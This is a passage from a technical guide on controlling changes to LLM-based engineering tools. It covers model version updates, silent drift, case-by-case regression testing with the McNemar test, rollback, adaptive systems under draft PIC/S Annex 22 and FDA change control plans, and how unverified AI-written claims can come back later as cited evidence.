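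The 28.0% must be a share of all judgements, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the older model's correct ones. The older model was correct about 58% of the time, and 28% of that is only 16 percentage points, too few to account for the 20 to 22 point fall in accuracy. The newer model therefore got wrong nearly half of the judgements that the older one had got right.

The study is directly relevant to any company that uses an LLM as a judge or to rank retrieved passages, because updating that LLM changes a checker or the search even if the model that writes the recommendations stays the same. However, the study covers grading search results rather than engineering, and human graders disagree about relevance more than engineers disagree about a current limit.

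After an update, a company has to rerun its cases to find out which ones broke. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict such failures in small open-weight models, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its word probabilities had moved. No signal worked best across all tasks and updates, and most of them require access to the model's internal values, which hosted services don't provide.

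Updates can also change the format of an output. In a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version wrapped its results in extra data and another wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. Such changes can stop a checker from reading the recommended wire gauge. The paper also reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the provider may have changed its infrastructure without announcing it. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain the failure, and two runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

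Most providers let customers pin a version, which means requesting one exact release instead of a name that always points to the newest. Pinning may still leave the provider free to change the serving software or the safety filters, and it ends when the provider retires the release. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire hosted versions within 12 to 18 months of general availability and don't always publish a list of changes. Terms differ between providers and can change, so a company should settle several points in its own contract:

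- whether each response names the exact model version
- how much notice the provider gives before retirement
- how long the old and new versions overlap
- whether the provider announces changes to serving software and filters
- whether the customer can audit these changes

In the summer of 2026, EMA asked its experts how a manufacturer can keep track of changes in a cloud-based supply chain.

A model's retirement date limits how long its validation lasts. If a provider retires a model 15 months after its release, and a company tests it from month three to month six, the company can use it for nine months and has to test the successor during the last three.

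### The control procedure

The company can handle every change in the same way:

1. Detect the change.
2. Classify it.
3. Rerun the relevant tests.
4. Compare the results case by case.
5. Approve the change or roll it back.
6. Identify past recommendations that need another look.

The automatic comparisons in the first table detect most changes. To detect silent ones, software can send a few fixed requests every night and compare the recommended gauge and the cited clause with the approved answers. Comparing the full text would raise an alarm almost every night, because the wording varies even when the system hasn't changed. If a silent change breaks 5% of requests, 30 independent requests have a 79% chance of including at least one that fails. If it breaks 1%, the chance is only 26%. Repeating the same 30 requests the next night adds very little, so it is better to draw a different 30 each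 night from a larger set.

The classification determines how much to retest. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically rerunning a frozen set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. The reruns are meant to find new errors, so differences in wording don't count. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh set of cases that differ from the usual ones. This is good advice, since developers who keep seeing the same cases end up tuning the prompts to them.

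| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New model or hosted version | All cases for every prompt, plus fresh cases |
| Reworded prompt | All cases for the task that uses it |
| New serving software | A random sample of cases, each run several times |
| New revision of a specification | All cases that depend on it, after engineers update the answers, plus a sample of others |
| New embedding model | Search results for all cases, then the full set |
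| New or edited checker rule | The rule's test designs, plus designs approved earlier |

The sample of other cases is necessary because a new document can push an old one out of the search results for an unrelated question.

If the provider replaces the model before a small design office has collected all its test cases, the office can reuse the requests and their reference answers with the next model, provided that the developers haven't tuned the new system on them. The old model's results don't count toward validating the new one. If one model gets 150 cases right and its successor gets another 149 right, the office has not shown an error rate below 1% for either.

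Engineers can roll back only while the old version exists, so testing has to start well before its retirement date. They also need a way to work without the LLM if both versions are unavailable. Each part of the configuration needs its own rollback, because restoring the whole system to last month's state after a bad prompt change could also bring back a superseded specification.

Past recommendations need review in three situations. If a silent change went undetected for three weeks, every recommendation from that period is suspect. If a new revision changes a limit, the company has to check the revision's effectivity and review earlier recommendations that relied on the old limit. If the new version of the system gets a case right that the old one got wrong, the old version may have made the same mistake in real work. The company can use the trace records to search for affected recommendations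 by configuration and cited clause. If the search finds 60 recommendations and 12 are already in released drawings, engineers should start with those 12.

### A paired comparison on 300 cases

Suppose a company runs the same 300 cases through the approved version and a proposed one.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 271 | 14 |
| Old version wrong | 4 | 11 |

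Accuracy falls from 275 + 10, or 285 cases (95.0%), to 275 (91.7%). The 282 cases with the same result under both versions provide no information about which is better, so the comparison depends on the 18 that changed. If the update were equally likely to break a case as to fix one, the 18 changes would behave like tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, is

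p = 2 × [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + C(18,2) + C(18,3) + C(18,4)] / 2¹⁸ = 2 × 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.03

Here C(18,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 18. This is the exact McNemar test. A p-value of 0.03 is fairly good evidence that the new version is worse on this kind of work. A test that ignores the pairing and compares 15 errors with 25 gives a p-value above 0.1, so a team using it might dismiss the difference as chance.

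The test assumes that the cases are independent. If ten of the 14 new failures occur because the new model writes "18AWG" without a space and the checker can't parse it, they are one failure, and a small repair may fix them all. Someone therefore has to read every changed case before drawing a conclusion. Running the old version twice first and comparing the results also helps. If six cases change between those runs, a few of the 18 are probably ordinary variation.

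RADE offers a simpler measure of changes in how the system handles requests. The measure is the share of cases in which two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. If nine of the 300 cases change from a recommendation to an abstention, and no other outcome changes, the measure is 3%. It can't detect a recommendation changing from 18 AWG to 20 AWG, because both versions gave an answer, so the company also has to score correctness.

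A high p-value doesn't show that an update is safe. If an update gets five cases wrong that the previous version got right, and corrects none, p is about 0.06, which is still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A single new critical error can block the release regardless of the average score. Suppose the new version fixes 20 wrong labels but recommends an undersized wire in one case that the old version got right. The corrected labels raise the average, but they don't compensate for an overheated wire bundle. The case also represents a class of similar requests, and the company doesn't know how many of them now fail. A delay usually does little harm because the company can keep using an approved version that handles the case correctly. The block should stay until engineers have found the cause, repaired it and tested the repair on new cases of the same kind.

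### Annex 22's operating clauses

The last part of the PIC/S draft covers models in use, and a design office can use its clauses as a checklist:

- Clause 10.1 puts the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control before use. The company has to document every change, including changes to physical objects that the model uses as input, and decide whether to retest. It has to justify fully any decision not to.
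- Clause 10.2 requires configuration control and effective measures to detect unauthorised changes.
- Clause 10.3 requires regular monitoring of performance. The draft's example of a cause is a change in lighting, which could affect a model that inspects images.
- Clause 10.4 requires regular checks that the inputs still fall within the intended use, with defined measures of drift.
- Clause 10.5 requires records of human review if the company tested the model less because a person makes the decision. Depending on the risk, this may mean reviewing every output.

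The clauses correspond fairly closely to the kinds of drift described above. The main gap is that the draft has no separate clause for changes to the governing documents, whose rules define a correct answer. Clause 10.2 is hard to satisfy with a hosted model, because the customer can observe the provider's changes only through their effects.

GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that the regulators have finished reviewing comments on the draft, so its clauses may still change before the final text. EMA asked experts how guardrails can stay effective when the underlying model changes. Rerunning the guardrails' tests after every model update is the minimum.

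### Systems that adapt

Some systems save corrections, adjust their search ranking to users' clicks or retrain on accepted answers. A company can treat them in three ways.

The company can freeze the system and switch off all learning. This is the easiest state to test and the one that draft Annex 22 assumes. A frozen system repeats known mistakes until somebody repairs it, and its document index goes out of date unless the company makes an exception for new revisions.

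An organization can collect proposed changes and release them in tested batches, for example once a quarter. Engineers' corrections go into a queue, someone verifies them, and the system changes only after the batch passes the regression tests. Urgent changes, such as a lower current limit, need a faster route. Until such an update passes its tests, the system should abstain on questions that depend on the changed clause.

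Finally, it can approve limits in advance and allow any change that stays within them. The FDA does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans, and finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled device software in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a plan with the device, describing the intended modifications, the protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without new submissions, as long as it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

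These plans concern medical devices. They give an aircraft design office no legal permission, and they don't cover an LLM that a drug manufacturer uses in its quality unit. An engineering company can still borrow the format for its internal approvals. A plan for the wire-sizing system might look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Add a new revision of a specification that the index already contains |
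| Tests | All cases that depend on it, plus 50 others chosen at random |
| Limits | No new critical error and at most two other newly wrong cases |
| If a limit fails | Suspend recommendations that rely on the specification |
| Outside the plan | Any change to the model, prompts, embedding model or checkers |

For most design offices, releasing changes in tested batches is the best default, with a short plan like this one for routine document updates. Approving limits in advance works only if the tests can detect the harm a change might do. Nobody can set useful limits in advance for a new model, because it may make kinds of errors that the existing test cases don't include. A system that keeps learning from each user is a poor choice for safety-critical work, because no one has tested the version that the next engineer uses.

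### When approved text returns as evidence

Keeping unverified AI-written text out of the document index only partly solves the problem of AI text later serving as a source. Approved text can still contain unverified claims, because an engineer who approves a design may not have checked every sentence in the note that explains it.

In the bracket example from the first section, an LLM recommends a suitable steel but cites a fatigue test that nobody ran. The reviewer approves the change because the steel is suitable, and the design note enters the index as a released document. A year later, an engineer asks about a more heavily loaded bracket. The search returns the note, and the LLM cites the fatigue test from it. Her design note enters the index as well. After three such changes, a search for this steel returns four released documents that all mention the test. A source check passes because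 the documents are current and contain the cited words.

Four measures break the loop. The first is to give each indexed document a role. Specifications, test reports and measured data can support a claim, while design notes can only show what the company did before. The LLM may still retrieve a note as a precedent, but the support check must reject it as evidence for a limit or test result.

The company should also trace each citation to its origin. The four notes lead to a fatigue test with no report number, so the claim has no support. Reviewers should see how many independent origins a claim has, because the number of passages that agree can grow without new evidence.

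When a source changes, software should flag every text that depends on it. Suppose a note correctly gives 10 A for bundled 18 AWG wire under revision D, and revision E then lowers the limit. The note is still a valid record of the old decision, but anyone who follows it now could exceed the new limit.

To test these controls, the team can add a false statement to a design note in a copy of the index, then ask a question that the note appears to answer. If the system presents the statement as established fact, the controls have failed.

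The same loop can affect the regression tests. The PIC/S draft advises against using generative AI to produce test data or the correct answers. If a team saves time by using approved LLM recommendations as the answer key, the key will treat any error the reviewers missed as correct. When a better model corrects that error, the test will score the correction as a new error, and the company may therefore keep the worse version.
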